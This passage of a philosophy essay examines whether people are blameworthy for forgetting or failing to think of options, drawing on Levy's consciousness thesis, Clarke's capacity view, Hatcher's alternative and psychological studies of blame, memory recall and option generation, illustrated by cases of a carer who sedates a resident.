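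This only moves the difficulty, because Levy can ask whether it was up to Ann to realise that she needed to attend. Clarke's appeal to reliability is more promising. If Carol turns off the hot plate on 299 mornings out of 300, her remembering doesn't seem to be a matter of luck. But her reliability more obviously justifies predicting that she will remember than demanding that she does. We also expect a good alarm clock to go off, but we don't blame it when it doesn't. Clarke needs Carol's memory to belong to her in a way that lets her be at fault when it fails, which isn't true of the clock and its mechanism. Sher's origination requirement may help, because a lapse that comes from a person's own attitudes and habits is more plausibly *hers* than one that merely happens in her head.

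Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless make a related objection about ability. A violinist on an aeroplane has the general ability to play the violin, but she can't play one now if her instrument is in the hold. They doubt that someone who has forgotten a task has more than this general ability to do it, and they don't see how doing it is still up to her. Clarke agrees that Carol couldn't have turned off the hot plate intentionally without thinking of it, but he denies that she had to be thinking of it to be *able* to. The hot plate was within reach and her memory was working. The violinist lacks something outside herself that no effort of hers could supply, whereas Carol needed only a thought she was capable of having. The two sides disagree about whether that is enough for control, and Clarke's distinction doesn't settle the question.

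Matthew Talbert objects on different grounds. He thinks moral blame responds to ill will, and that merely failing to do something one could have done doesn't show any. We might feel disappointed or frustrated with a person who forgets, but we shouldn't resent her. Zimmerman similarly denies that an ordinary lapse of memory can make someone morally culpable, since it needn't reflect anything morally objectionable about her. The hardest cases for Clarke are those in which nobody doubts that the person cared. *Responsibility for Forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) reports that an average of 37 children a year have died of heatstroke in the United States since 1998 because their parents forgot them in hot cars.

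Clarke concedes that resentment may be out of place when someone forgets in this way. But he thinks anger can still be appropriate, because even if she had concern for others, she failed to *show* it in what she did. Carol cares about her roommates, and she should have expressed that by turning off the hot plate that morning. Clarke and Talbert may not disagree much here. Both allow some negative response to the forgetful person and both doubt that resentment is the right one, so how far they disagree depends largely on whether the anger Clarke has in mind counts as blame. They differ even less when a person forgets because she doesn't much care, since Talbert can blame her for her indifference.

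The carer in case B gave the sedative because she feared the man would fall. She showed him no ill will, so Talbert would presumably excuse her. Clarke would ask whether she could have thought of ringing the doctor, and it seems she could have, since she had done so on other nights.

### How people judge forgetting and unawareness

Clarke's argument depends heavily on what people ordinarily assume about each other, and psychologists and philosophers have started to test those assumptions. In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi gave 1,070 people recruited online a short story about a train. Someone with a broken leg gets on and finds no free seats, and a seated passenger doesn't get up. The passenger was awake in some versions and asleep in others, and was either "you" or someone called Alex. Each participant then rated one of three statements from 1 to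 7: that the passenger ought to give up the seat, deserved blame, or deserved forgiveness.

Participants mostly agreed with blaming a passenger who was awake and disagreed with blaming one who was asleep. The pattern was reversed for forgiveness. Whether the passenger was Alex or the participant made no significant difference to either judgment. Yet participants mostly agreed that even the sleeping passenger *ought* to give up the seat. The most common answer was 6 for a sleeping passenger and 7 for one who was awake. People seem to separate whether someone did what he ought to do from whether he is to blame, as Rosen does.

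The result supports the idea that ignorance can excuse, but that idea is compatible with every view in this debate. A sleeping man has no belief about the person on crutches, in mind or in memory, and he isn't in a position to notice her. An experiment can distinguish the dispositional and capacity views from the strict view only if it involves someone who knows something relevant but fails to think of it.

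Murray and colleagues tested a case like that. Randy promises his wife that he will buy special ingredients for a friend's birthday cake on his way home. Just before he gets into the car, he takes a phone call about his job. Thinking about the call, he drives past the shop and gets home after it has closed. The researchers varied how much Randy cared about the errand and how stressful the news was. In their first study, 281 people rated whether it was his fault, whether his wife could fairly blame him, and whether he should feel guilty. In their second, 399 people read an improved version and rated his blame, fault, guilt and moral responsibility. In the more stressful version, his employer is laying him off and he is about to lose his health insurance.

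Participants blamed Randy less when he was under more stress, which fits the capacity view, since stress makes it harder for people to use the capacities they have. In the second study, stress accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in blame ratings that the other factors left unexplained, and how much Randy cared accounted for about 3 per cent. Murray and colleagues concluded from the whole series, including a third study with different stories, that stress affects how responsible we hold people for forgetting and that how much they care doesn't. That conclusion is a little too strong for the first two studies, where participants blamed Randy slightly but significantly more when he cared less. Talbert would expect a difference in that direction, though presumably a larger one.

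*The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness*, a later paper by Irving, Murray and colleagues, looked more closely at how control affects blame. In its first study, 240 people read about Randy, who burned a friend's birthday cake because his mind was elsewhere. In one version his mind was wandering, and he could easily have pulled it back to the cake. In the other it was racing with worries, and he couldn't. The story also described him as either forgetful or conscientious by nature. On a scale from 1 to 7, average blame was 5.26 for the forgetful Randy and 4.93 for the conscientious one when he could have pulled his mind back, and 3.84 and 3.55 when he couldn't. The difference between forgetful and conscientious was not statistically significant. A second study, with 255 people and a story about a man who misses his bus stop, found the same pattern, although blame was about 5 even when his mind was racing.

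Surprisingly, a reputation for forgetfulness made no difference. Irving and colleagues explain this with evidence from three further studies of 596 people in total. People tend to think that a forgetful person has less control over his thoughts, so they blame him less. But they also see his forgetfulness as a character flaw and blame him more for it, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Capacity theorists can explain the first tendency, since someone with a poor memory could less easily have remembered. The second fits better with the idea that blame responds to what an act reveals about a person, which is part of Sher's view but not Clarke's.

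People can't observe how well others control their thoughts, so they have to estimate it. Murray and Krasich (2022), with several co-authors, propose that people start from how much control they think they have over their own thoughts. If so, someone who thinks she rarely loses track of things may judge the carer harshly because she assumes that remembering the doctor would have been easy. Judgments may also depend on what the person being judged knows. In three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated people who had relevant knowledge as having done more to *cause* an outcome than people who lacked it, even when both did the same thing. They did so because they could more easily imagine ways the knowledgeable person could have prevented it. That would count against the carer in case B, who knows about the doctor, compared with a carer who has never heard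 of him.

In the largest and most recent of these investigations, *Forgetting and blame*, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ran seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 people in total. People usually blamed someone more when he attributed his failure to forgetting, apparently because they thought he could and should have prevented it. Forgetting reduced blame only when it seemed harder to prevent, for instance because the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

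This is close to what Clarke says about ordinary judgment, and it is awkward for anyone who thinks that the strict view is common sense. Zimmerman and Rosen never claimed that it was. They argue that we blame people far too readily, so a survey showing that we do doesn't refute them. The cake stories also don't compare how people judge someone who forgot an errand with how they judge someone who remembered it and decided not to bother, which is the comparison between cases B and A. But the findings do suggest that if the carer told the resident's family that the duty doctor had slipped her mind, they would probably blame her more, unless she could show that she had tried to think of everything she could do.

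## What did Levy come to think, and why?

By 2014 Levy no longer held that a wrongdoer must be consciously thinking that her act is wrong. In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), he defended a weaker condition, that a person can be to blame for an act only if her reasoning can easily draw on the facts that make it bad and those facts already influence what she does. His position falls between Zimmerman's, which requires her to have the thought in mind, and Clarke's, which requires only that she should and could have had it.

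Levy still thought that luck rules out responsibility altogether. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, explains why Levy nevertheless wrote a book arguing that responsibility requires consciousness. Levy expected people to accept this more readily than the claim that nobody is ever responsible, and he hoped that accepting it would lead them to blame fewer people unjustly. He was looking only for a necessary condition, so someone who meets it may still be blameless for other reasons.

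### Which facts she must be aware of

Levy's "consciousness thesis" is that a person is responsible for an act only if she is conscious of some of the facts that give it its moral significance, such as the facts that make a bad act bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this suggests that he had moved from requiring *de dicto* awareness to requiring *de re* awareness. To be responsible, a thief no longer has to think "this is wrong", but he does have to be aware of some of what makes it wrong.

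In one of Levy's examples, a man steals a bag that he believes belongs to a poor widow, but she is actually rich and has thrown the bag away. Levy thinks the man may still be to blame, because blame depends on what the person takes the facts to be. Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, calls the thief Zac and uses the example against Zimmerman and Rosen. Hatcher argues that Zac could easily lack the belief that he is acting wrongly, and that his belief that the bag belongs to a poor widow seems quite enough to make him blameworthy.

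Levy's wording is sometimes stricter. A review of *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) in *Philosophy in Review* quotes him as requiring that people be "conscious of the moral significance of their actions". Caruso also reports that they must be aware of the relevant facts under an appropriate description. A carer who thought only that she was tipping a white powder into a glass of water would not be aware, in the right way, that she was drugging someone. She needs to see her act in terms that show why it matters, though she doesn't need to judge it right or wrong.

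Levy uses "consciousness" to mean having information available, whatever that feels like. He could therefore accept that a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that processes information as we do but feels nothing, has all the awareness his thesis requires. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, disputes this. Volkov (2016), in *The "Consciousness Thesis" and Moral Responsibility in Neil Levy's Research*, also thinks the definition is the weak point. Philosophers who hold that a person's beliefs depend on how things feel to her will say that available information isn't enough. Those who hold that we ascribe beliefs to a person by interpreting what she does will say that a belief can be hers even if she can't easily report it.

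### What "personally available" means

Levy calls the kind of awareness he requires *personal availability*. Information is personally available to someone if she can retrieve it easily and without effort for use in reasoning, and if it is "online", meaning that it is guiding her behaviour. Retrieval is easy if she would recall the information "given a large range of ordinary cues", without special prompting such as a leading question.

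The Stanford Encyclopedia's note mentions only easy retrieval, and it cites page 31 of the book for Levy's denial that the belief must be occurrent. Yet Caruso quotes Levy, on the same page, as requiring contents that are "occurrent", in the sense of shaping behaviour or cognition. The two reports are consistent if "occurrent" has two meanings. Levy no longer required the person to be consciously thinking of the information, but he still required the information to be having some effect.

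A cyclist who turns left because the road ahead is closed meets this condition even if she isn't thinking about the closure, because the closure guides her turn and almost any question about her route would bring it to mind.

King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, retell Levy's example of why influence alone is not enough. A woman forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to spend the evening with friends. As she dresses, she picks out the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date influences her choice, but she evidently can't retrieve it easily, since she has seen her husband, the calendar and the wedding photographs all week without remembering. Levy doesn't think this influence makes her responsible for forgetting.

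They also give a case in which she could easily retrieve the date but nothing prompts her to. She always remembers at home, but this year she is travelling somewhere remote and has no contact with her husband. We would be more inclined to excuse her. This is weak support for the online requirement, though, because the lack of reminders would explain that inclination just as well.

Levy's reason, which Hatcher quotes, is that people sometimes discover what they think by asking themselves and noticing what they are disposed to say. In such cases the belief starts to guide them only because they have retrieved it, so it wasn't available beforehand. Hatcher replies that this may be true of some retrievable beliefs, but that Levy has given no reason to think it is true of every retrievable belief a person isn't using.

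### Which of the carers meets the test?

In all four cases, the carer knows that she is sedating a man without authority and at some risk. If those facts are what make her act bad, she meets Levy's condition in every case, and it doesn't matter whether she thought of the duty doctor. But the fact that she could have rung the doctor may be part of what makes it bad, since sedating the man might have been a regrettable necessity if there had been nobody to ring. Suppose, then, that her belief that she could ring the doctor must itself be personally available.

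In case A the carer is already thinking of the call, so she doesn't have to retrieve it. Whether the call guides her behaviour is less clear, since she rejects it and gives the sedative anyway. But the wording on page 31 also allows information to guide a person by shaping her thinking, and the call did shape hers. If information guided her only when she acted on it, she wouldn't be aware of the call in Levy's sense even though she considered it, which can't be right.

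In case B the carer could easily bring the doctor to mind, and on the encyclopedia's account of Levy that may be enough to make her belief personally available. On the full definition it isn't, because the belief has no effect on her tonight and so isn't online. Levy's change of mind therefore doesn't make her open to blame, even though she is the clearest example of dispositional awareness.

It does expose the carer who once decided never to ring the rude doctor, because that decision still guides her and she could easily recall it.

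The carer in case C fails the easy-retrieval condition because only the induction sheet would remind her. Her case shows most clearly why some dispositional beliefs don't count for Levy. They are in memory, but ordinary cues don't bring them to mind. In case D, the carer has no belief about the doctor to retrieve. She could quickly form one by reasoning, but Levy's definition concerns recall.

### The global workspace

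Levy cares about availability because of global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and that Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues later developed into a theory of the brain. On this theory, the mind contains many specialised systems that do much of their work unconsciously and separately. Information becomes conscious when its activity passes a threshold, usually because attention has boosted it. It then becomes available to many systems at once, including those for planning, deciding, speaking, forming long-term memories and reacting emotionally. Psychologists call this "global broadcasting", and the shared store from which information is broadcast is the global workspace.

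The workspace has limited capacity, so information has to compete for entry. A guest at a party may not notice the conversations behind her until somebody says her name. In a well-known experiment, people counting basketball passes often fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk across the court.

According to Caruso, Levy claimed that almost all neuroscientists working on consciousness accept the theory. King and Carruthers also adopt it but reject his conclusion, so they disagree with him about what the theory implies for blame.

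Levy says that, empirically, personally available information is information that the mind broadcasts. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because easy retrieval concerns what *would* happen given a cue, whereas broadcasting happens now. While the cyclist thinks about lunch, her belief about the closed road is guiding her and would come back at once, but it is doubtful that her mind is broadcasting it. If it isn't, Levy must either say that she isn't aware of the closure, which returns him almost to the strict view, or count her as aware without being able to use arguments that depend on broadcasting.

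### Control and self-expression

Levy's argument from control begins with people who do complicated things while asleep. In May 1987 Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, got up from his couch, drove 23 kilometres to his wife's parents' home, strangled her father until he lost consciousness and stabbed her mother to death. He had a family history of sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal. Levy also cites a woman who took a sleeping drug, sent three emails in six minutes inviting friends to dinner, and remembered none of it.

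He explains such behaviour by "action scripts", sequences of movements practised so thoroughly that each step triggers the next, as in changing gear. A script can respond to cues such as the layout of the streets, but only if practice has built them into it. Parks's mother-in-law begged him to stop, but it made no difference. Levy argues that only broadcast information can adjust behaviour in the light of everything else a person knows and cares about.

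He then uses John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's undemanding account of control, on which a person controls what she does if it comes from a process that regularly recognises reasons, including moral ones, and can act on them. A script doesn't meet even this standard. Levy concludes that people control an act's moral significance only when they are conscious of the facts that give it that significance.

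The other argument addresses philosophers who think a person is responsible for an act when it expresses who she is. Levy takes who she is to consist in her attitudes as a whole. An act expresses them only if she could have checked what she was doing against her other beliefs, values and commitments, and only broadcast information can be checked against all of these.

He applies both arguments to people who are wide awake. Uhlmann and Cohen asked participants to rate a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the researchers varied which was which. Either way, participants rated the man as better qualified and gave more weight to whichever quality he had. Levy holds that participants who would have rejected the decision if they had recognised it as sexist aren't directly to blame for it, because they consciously assessed only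 a plausible claim about what a police chief needs.

Even so, Levy doesn't excuse everyone influenced by something they haven't noticed. In another experiment, trainee priests came across a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and moaning. Of those told to hurry, 10 per cent stopped to help, against 63 per cent of those with plenty of time. Levy thinks those who walked by can be responsible, because they apparently knew what they were doing.

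Like the trainee priests, the carer in case B knows what she is doing to the man in front of her. Like the people choosing a police chief, she weighs her options without something that would have changed the result. But she lacks a thought about the doctor, whereas they didn't notice an attitude that was influencing them. Levy's arguments explain well why she couldn't weigh calling the doctor against giving the sedative, but they don't show that she had no control over whether she stopped to look for other options.

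The sleepwalkers may support Levy less than they seem to. King and Carruthers point out that in sleepwalking the brain's decision-making areas and most of its evaluative networks are inactive. Parks may be blameless because his values could not affect what he did, and that isn't true of everyone who acts on unconscious information. The science is also disputed. Hatcher reports that Chandra Sripada thinks people have enough separate motivational systems to control their behaviour without integrating the information, and that Liad Mudrik and colleagues argue that unconscious processes can integrate it.

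### Is potential entry to the workspace enough?

Timmerman and Clancy (2015), in a review of *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, ask why information must actually be broadcast. Many attitudes that aren't in the workspace could enter it, and presumably would if the person cared enough. A sexist man who was strongly committed to equality would examine his assumptions about women and change them. If he hasn't, that may show tacit approval in the rest of his attitudes, in which case his sexism does express who he is. They suggest that defenders of control could similarly argue that an attitude is under a person's control to the extent that it would change in response to reasons if he cared.

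This is persuasive about long-standing attitudes, which a person has had years to examine, but less so about a failure to think of something on one night. The carer in case B has rung the doctor before, and nothing in the story suggests that she would have thought of him that night if she had cared more. Caring makes people more likely to remember, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Like dispositional awareness, potential entry needs a limit on which reminders count. If we count only ordinary cues, we get Levy's definition without the online requirement. This seems a better position than Levy's own if the aim is to treat dispositional awareness as real awareness. It allows blame in case B and excuses the carer in case C. But it needs a different defence, because Levy's arguments are about what broadcasting makes possible, and information that is merely ready for broadcast doesn't yet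 have those effects.

### Does the mind judge before we notice?

King and Carruthers deny that a person must be conscious of the relevant facts at all. They describe a brain network that monitors surroundings and memories outside the focus of attention and assesses them against the person's goals and values. If something seems important enough, attention shifts to it and it becomes conscious, which is how the guest at the party comes to hear her name. So a thought may stay unconscious partly because of the person's own values.

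They suggest that this may have happened to the woman who forgot her anniversary. The date on the calendar may have activated her knowledge, but not strongly enough to distract her from her plans. Her husband would naturally complain that she doesn't care enough. They would make more allowances for her if she had been preoccupied with serious problems at work than if she had been thinking about her fantasy football team. They draw the same conclusion, more uncomfortably, about some parents who leave a child in a hot car. If the belief that the child was in the car became active but didn't distract the parent from a meeting, he may have failed to show proper concern *in those circumstances*, however much he loves the child.

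Their argument weakens Levy's claim that only conscious information is assessed against a person's values. But it applies only if the knowledge became active, and they accept that we usually can't tell whether it did. If the telephone on the wall activated the carer's memory of the doctor and the man's struggling then suppressed it, her priorities played some part in what happened. If nothing activated the memory, it was never assessed against her values. Even in the first case, we have little reason to think worse of her, because the memory was competing with a frightened man who was about to fall.

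King and Carruthers still think that consciousness matters, because conscious reflection draws on more of a person's beliefs and values. Someone who carefully chooses the most wounding words is usually more to blame than someone who snaps the same words after a hard day. On their view, awareness tends to increase blame, and they don't have to say how much awareness a person needs to be blameworthy at all.

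### Hatcher's alternative

Hatcher agrees with Levy that blame requires consciousness but rejects the online requirement. Suppose Zac takes the bag because of an unconscious wish to impress his dead father, and the thought of the poor widow only makes it harder for him. He isn't conscious of any of the reasons for which he acts, and her poverty isn't one of them. He still seems blameworthy, because he takes the bag despite what he believes about her.

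Hatcher therefore proposes that a person can be to blame only for a response to a reason she is conscious of. A response can be something she does because of the reason or in spite of it. She is conscious of a reason if it is ready to influence her reasoning in her current state of mind, without anything reminding her of it.

This helps with cases of forgetting. George Sher describes Alessandra, who leaves her dog in the car while she collects her children from school on a hot day. A dispute at the school takes hours to resolve, and she forgets the dog. When she shut the car door, she was conscious that the dog was inside and that the day was hot. She had reasons to make sure she would remember, and Hatcher says we can blame her for failing to do so despite those reasons.

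The carer in case B isn't conscious of the call in Hatcher's sense, because she would need a reminder. But she is conscious that the sedative is unauthorised and risky, and those facts are reasons to stop and ask herself what else she could do. If those reasons could have moved her to ask, we can blame her under Hatcher's condition for going ahead without asking, though not for rejecting the call. The same goes for cases C and D. Going ahead without asking is a plausible description of what the carer did wrong. Levy could object, as he did to Clarke, that whether the question occurs to her is a matter of chance.

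Hatcher's argument for his condition doesn't depend on the workspace theory. Chimpanzees respond to reasons when they fight a rival, but only persons can be to blame, so blame must require a way of responding to reasons that only persons have. The capacity to reason is what makes someone a person. Hatcher concludes that the reason must be available to the person's reasoning, which is what he means by being conscious of it.

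Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's work suggests a different answer, that persons differ from chimpanzees in being able to grasp *moral* reasons, even unconsciously. Hatcher replies that if the concepts needed to grasp them are simple, like pain, chimpanzees have them too, and if they are complicated, many people lack them. He thinks it would be ad hoc to assume that they lie in between. But some moral concepts may well lie there. Nearly every adult understands what a promise is, for example, and probably no chimpanzee does. Arpaly and Schroeder would still have to show that the correct moral theory relies on concepts like that one.

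### How easy is "easily"?

Levy's phrase "a large range of ordinary cues" is vague. If a colleague asks the carer, "What else could you do?", that is an ordinary cue. "Shouldn't you ring the duty doctor?" is a leading question, and "Is there anyone who could help?" could be either. The carer's memory also fades gradually. She might have last rung the doctor a week ago, a year ago or once in her first month, and there is no particular point at which her belief stops being easy to retrieve.

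Whether she could easily have thought of the doctor also depends on which circumstances we consider. She might remember the doctor in nearly any conversation over afternoon tea but not at three in the morning with a man climbing out of bed. If we count only the cues she might meet in an emergency like this one, her failure to think of the doctor is some evidence that she couldn't easily have done so, and most people who forget under pressure will have an excuse. If we count the cues of an ordinary day, her belief qualifies, but that didn't make it any easier to retrieve when she needed it.

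A vague condition can still be a good one. Nobody can say exactly when a child becomes old enough to blame, though some children are clearly too young. But Levy's requirement is all-or-nothing, and a slight difference in memory seems too small to decide whether someone can be blamed at all. Easy retrieval would work better as a matter of degree, so that the harder it was for her to think of the doctor, the less she is to blame. The online requirement doesn't give a sharper line, because a belief can influence someone slightly or a great deal, and often neither she nor anyone else can tell whether it influenced her at all.

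Caruso's *If Consciousness is Necessary for Moral Responsibility* (2015) brings out another reason the line is unclear. He accepts Levy's thesis but argues that it excuses more people than Levy allows. In one experiment, participants unscrambled sentences and then had to find the experimenter, who was busy talking to somebody. Of those who had read words about rudeness, 67 per cent interrupted, compared with 16 per cent of those who had read words about politeness and 38 per cent of those who had read neither. King and Carruthers warn that researchers have reached no consensus about the nature or scope of such effects. If this effect is real, Caruso says, the people who interrupted probably weren't aware of being rude, because they had made up some acceptable reason for speaking. Levy would presumably say that they knew they were interrupting.

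Both can be right about what was in the participants' minds, since they disagree about which description of the act counts. The same difficulty could arise if the carer had told herself that she was giving the man something to help him settle, which is true but leaves out everything that was wrong with the act.

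## How many options do people have in mind when they choose?

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues report that people who have just chosen a dinner typically say they considered two to four dishes, although they could have cooked any of thousands. The carer at three in the morning probably had no more options than that in mind. If blame requires that the call was among them, she will often escape it. If it requires only that she had the call in memory, or could have thought of it, she will escape it less often, and how much less depends on how people recall what they know and what makes an option occur to them.

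### What people store and what they can recall

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, tested 948 high-school students in Toronto, 929 of whom gave usable results. Each student heard a recorded list of 12, 24 or 48 words once. The words were grouped by category, and each category's name came before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". The students had to remember the words but not the category names. Then half of each class got a sheet of blank lines to fill in, and the other half got a sheet with the category names.

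Students with the category names did better on every list, though the difference on one short list was not statistically significant. The gap was widest for 48 words from 48 different categories, where the category names raised recall by 126 per cent, from roughly 16 words to roughly 35. The two groups had heard the same words in the same way, and nobody had told them what kind of test to expect, so they must have had the same words stored when the test began. The students with blank sheets had therefore stored many words that they couldn't produce. Tulving and Pearlstone called these words available but not accessible. Levy uses "available" differently, since what he calls "personally available" is close to what they call accessible.

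A student who sees "weapons" might just guess "bomb". To check this, Tulving and Pearlstone looked up how often people produce the listed words when asked for examples of a category. Even on the list where the category names made the smallest reliable difference, students with the names got 1.7 more words right on average, and guessing would have given them only about 0.16. So they were mostly remembering, like the carer in case C when she sees the induction sheet. A student who guessed would be more like the carer in case D, who works out that there must be a doctor.

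The words that students recalled on a blank sheet correspond to case B, in which a general question would have been enough. The other words don't match case C as neatly, because category names are weaker hints than the induction sheet. The sheet names the duty doctor, so showing it to the carer is like showing a student the word "bomb" and asking whether it was on the list. The equivalent of a category name would be to ask the carer, "Is there anybody you could telephone?" The experiment suggests that this question would help the carer remember much that "What else could you do?" would not. Much of what people know may therefore lie somewhere between case B and case C.

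The category names helped by stopping students from missing whole categories. Where a category had two or four words, students who recalled any of them recalled 2.32 on average, with or without the category name. If people recall options in the same way, the carer in case B might not need reminding of the doctor himself. The idea of ringing *somebody* might be enough to bring the doctor to mind.

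These students were all trying to remember, a few minutes at most after hearing the list. The carer isn't trying to, so she could easily do worse. Recall also varies from one attempt to the next. Koriat (2000) notes that a person may fail to produce an acquaintance's name and then recall it later. He also describes a 1967 experiment of Tulving's in which people studied a list and tried to recall it three times. Only about half the words came back on all three attempts, though the rest presumably include words that never came back, so the figure doesn't measure how much recall varies. The variation gives some support to Levy's complaint that it is a matter of chance whether someone remembers.

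### Where options come from

Experiments on decisions usually give people a set of options and ask them to pick one. Johnson and Raab objected in *Take The First* (2003) that this leaves out an important part of many real decisions, which is coming up with the options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch found no systematic attempt to define an "option" in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* (2013), and argued that generating options is a distinct part of making a decision.

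A 2025 study, *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, illustrates the difference. People choosing between three snacks in front of them took all three into account. The researchers caution that this may not hold for larger sets or other kinds of choice. But the result suggests that a notice on the medicine cabinet saying "Have you rung the duty doctor?" would help the carer more than another hour of induction, because she would not have to think of the call herself.

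Some people may be better than others at thinking of options. In *The cognitive underpinnings of option generation in everyday life decision-making*, researchers gave 157 people a wide range of cognitive tests and asked them to suggest things to do in various everyday situations. The same mental abilities seemed to underlie their suggestions in every situation, so the researchers think we can treat generating options as one general ability. If they are right, a capacity theorist ought to expect less from a carer who has little of this ability, even if she is otherwise competent and cares about the residents.

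People can sometimes decide well without considering many options. Under Johnson and Raab's "take the first" rule, people in familiar situations, such as a handball player deciding where to pass, choose the first option that occurs to them. In a test of the rule on chess players, published in the *Journal of Expertise*, Raab and colleagues explain that it predicts a "less-is-more effect" for experts, who should do better with their first idea than by thinking up more. If experienced carers work like this, they may often have only one option in mind when they act. The strict view, applied to options, would then excuse them more readily than it excuses beginners who stop to wonder what to do. Zimmerman's exception for habitual wrongdoing wouldn't cover a carer who had dealt with restless residents for twenty years but had never before given an unauthorised sedative.

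*Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, defines an option as a mental representation of a course of behaviour that the person takes to be feasible for her. On this definition, unlike the one used so far, the call isn't one of the carer's options in case B. The definition explains why people choose from so few options, because they can form only so many representations. It also separates two reasons why an option might be missing. Someone from a poor family may be unable to imagine becoming a doctor, or may imagine it but assume that it isn't for people like her.

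But the abstract makes the stronger prediction that if a person *can* represent a course of action and it still doesn't become an option for her, she must have judged it infeasible. That doesn't fit case B, in which the carer knows the call is feasible but hasn't thought of it, so any account of missing options needs to allow for forgetting.

### The value that brings options to mind

Morris and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging how good an action is. A person can work out how well it suits the present situation, or she can rely on a stored average of how well it has turned out in the past, which they call its *cached value*. Serving steak may have a high cached value, but she has to think to see that it would be a bad choice tonight because her guest is a vegetarian. Morris and colleagues propose that people use cached values to bring a few candidates to mind, and then judge only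 those by how well they suit the situation.

They first used a simulation to show why this would make sense. An agent has 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action would be now takes one unit, performing an action takes 25, and looking up a cached value takes no time. An agent that evaluates every action makes the best choice but has time to act only once, while an agent that relies on cached values alone can act 41 times but often chooses badly. Except where cached values perfectly predicted current ones, the agents that earned the most used cached values to pick between 2 and 12 candidates and evaluated only those. So considering only a handful of options may be the best use of a person's time, even though she will sometimes miss the right answer when the situation is unusual.

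In one study, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was chewy, moist or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the occasion. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66 per cent scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13 per cent below it, while 49 per cent scored above the midpoint for suitability and 33 per cent below it. Of the dishes people chose, 85 per cent scored above the midpoint for suitability. People mostly thought of dishes they liked in general, and then mostly chose ones that suited the occasion.

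A later study also asked how often people ate each dish, in case people simply think of the dishes they eat most often. How much they liked a dish was a much better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it.

Other studies used the months of the year so that the researchers could decide what each month was worth. They assigned each month between 1 and 12 points at random, and participants learned the values by choosing between pairs of months. Participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers told them that the points no longer mattered, but months with more points were still more likely to come to mind. The effect was small, with each extra point raising the odds by about 3 per cent in the first of these studies. The points had no detectable influence on which month people finally chose.

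Morris and colleagues asked some people for their favourite meal and others for the meal they would *least* like someone to cook them. The second group was over six times more likely to think of a dish they liked than the first group was to think of one they disliked. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because people like more dishes than they dislike, but a version with equal numbers of liked and disliked months pointed the same way. They consider that version preliminary because only one of its two rounds of data gave a significant result. If the pattern is real, people can't easily stop options that have been good before from coming to mind, even when they are looking for bad ones.

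All of this evidence relies on people's memory of their own thinking. Morris and colleagues asked people afterwards to avoid interfering with the decision, and a 2026 study partly supports that concern. In *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*, researchers asked people to generate possible outcomes of a gamble, and in one experiment people's choices differed before and after doing so. The researchers warn that the outcomes people generate on request may differ from those they consider unprompted.

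People also tend to think of what they have thought of before. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions* (2025), a paper on how children and adults come up with questions, describes this as common to many problems with too many possible answers, such as naming a pet or planning dinner. People reuse old possibilities, including other people's, and combine them into new ones. This makes case B more surprising than case C, because the carer in case B has rung the doctor on other nights, and people usually fall back on solutions they already have. The carer in case C heard about him once, two years ago, and has never rung him.

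### Acts that seem impossible

People's moral views also seem to affect which actions they treat as possible. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) had participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as a man whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and judge whether various solutions were possible. The solutions, 144 in all, were ordinary (taking a taxi), irrational (selling the car in exchange for a lift), immoral (hijacking another car) or physically impossible (levitating). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect.

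Everyone agreed that he could take a taxi. But according to Phillips's own account in TheScienceBreaker, *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, participants in a hurry called the immoral and irrational solutions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while those with time to think rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives higher figures for immoral acts alone, about a quarter with time to reflect and as many as half without it. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the finding and found that it depended on how bad the act was, with killing a person and torturing a child as their examples. They had also expected a wartime setting to change what people treated as possible, since killing enemy soldiers is permitted in war, but it didn't have the effect they predicted.

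Phillips and Knobe, in *The psychological representation of modality*, think that when people reason about any kind of possibility, they consider only a limited set at any moment and tend to leave out whatever is physically impossible, very unlikely or wrong. This is why somebody can say "You can't keep treating her that way" to a person who obviously can. Children between three and five even say that bad acts are impossible or would take magic. *How we know what not to think*, a review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), similarly concludes that people by default consider actions that are likely and generally valuable.

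The carer has thought of the wrongful option and not the permissible one, which is the reverse of what the experiments would lead us to expect. One explanation is that giving a sedative doesn't look wrong to her in the way that hijacking a car does. Nurses give residents sedatives every evening, and her act differs only in lacking a doctor's permission. Another is that the participants were judging what a character in a story could do, whereas she was thinking of something to do herself. Cushman suggests in the Harvard Gazette that the default may help people behave well, because an act that seems impossible can't tempt them. If so, it protects them much better against obvious wrongs than against wrongs that resemble ordinary work.

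### How often would people meet the strict condition?

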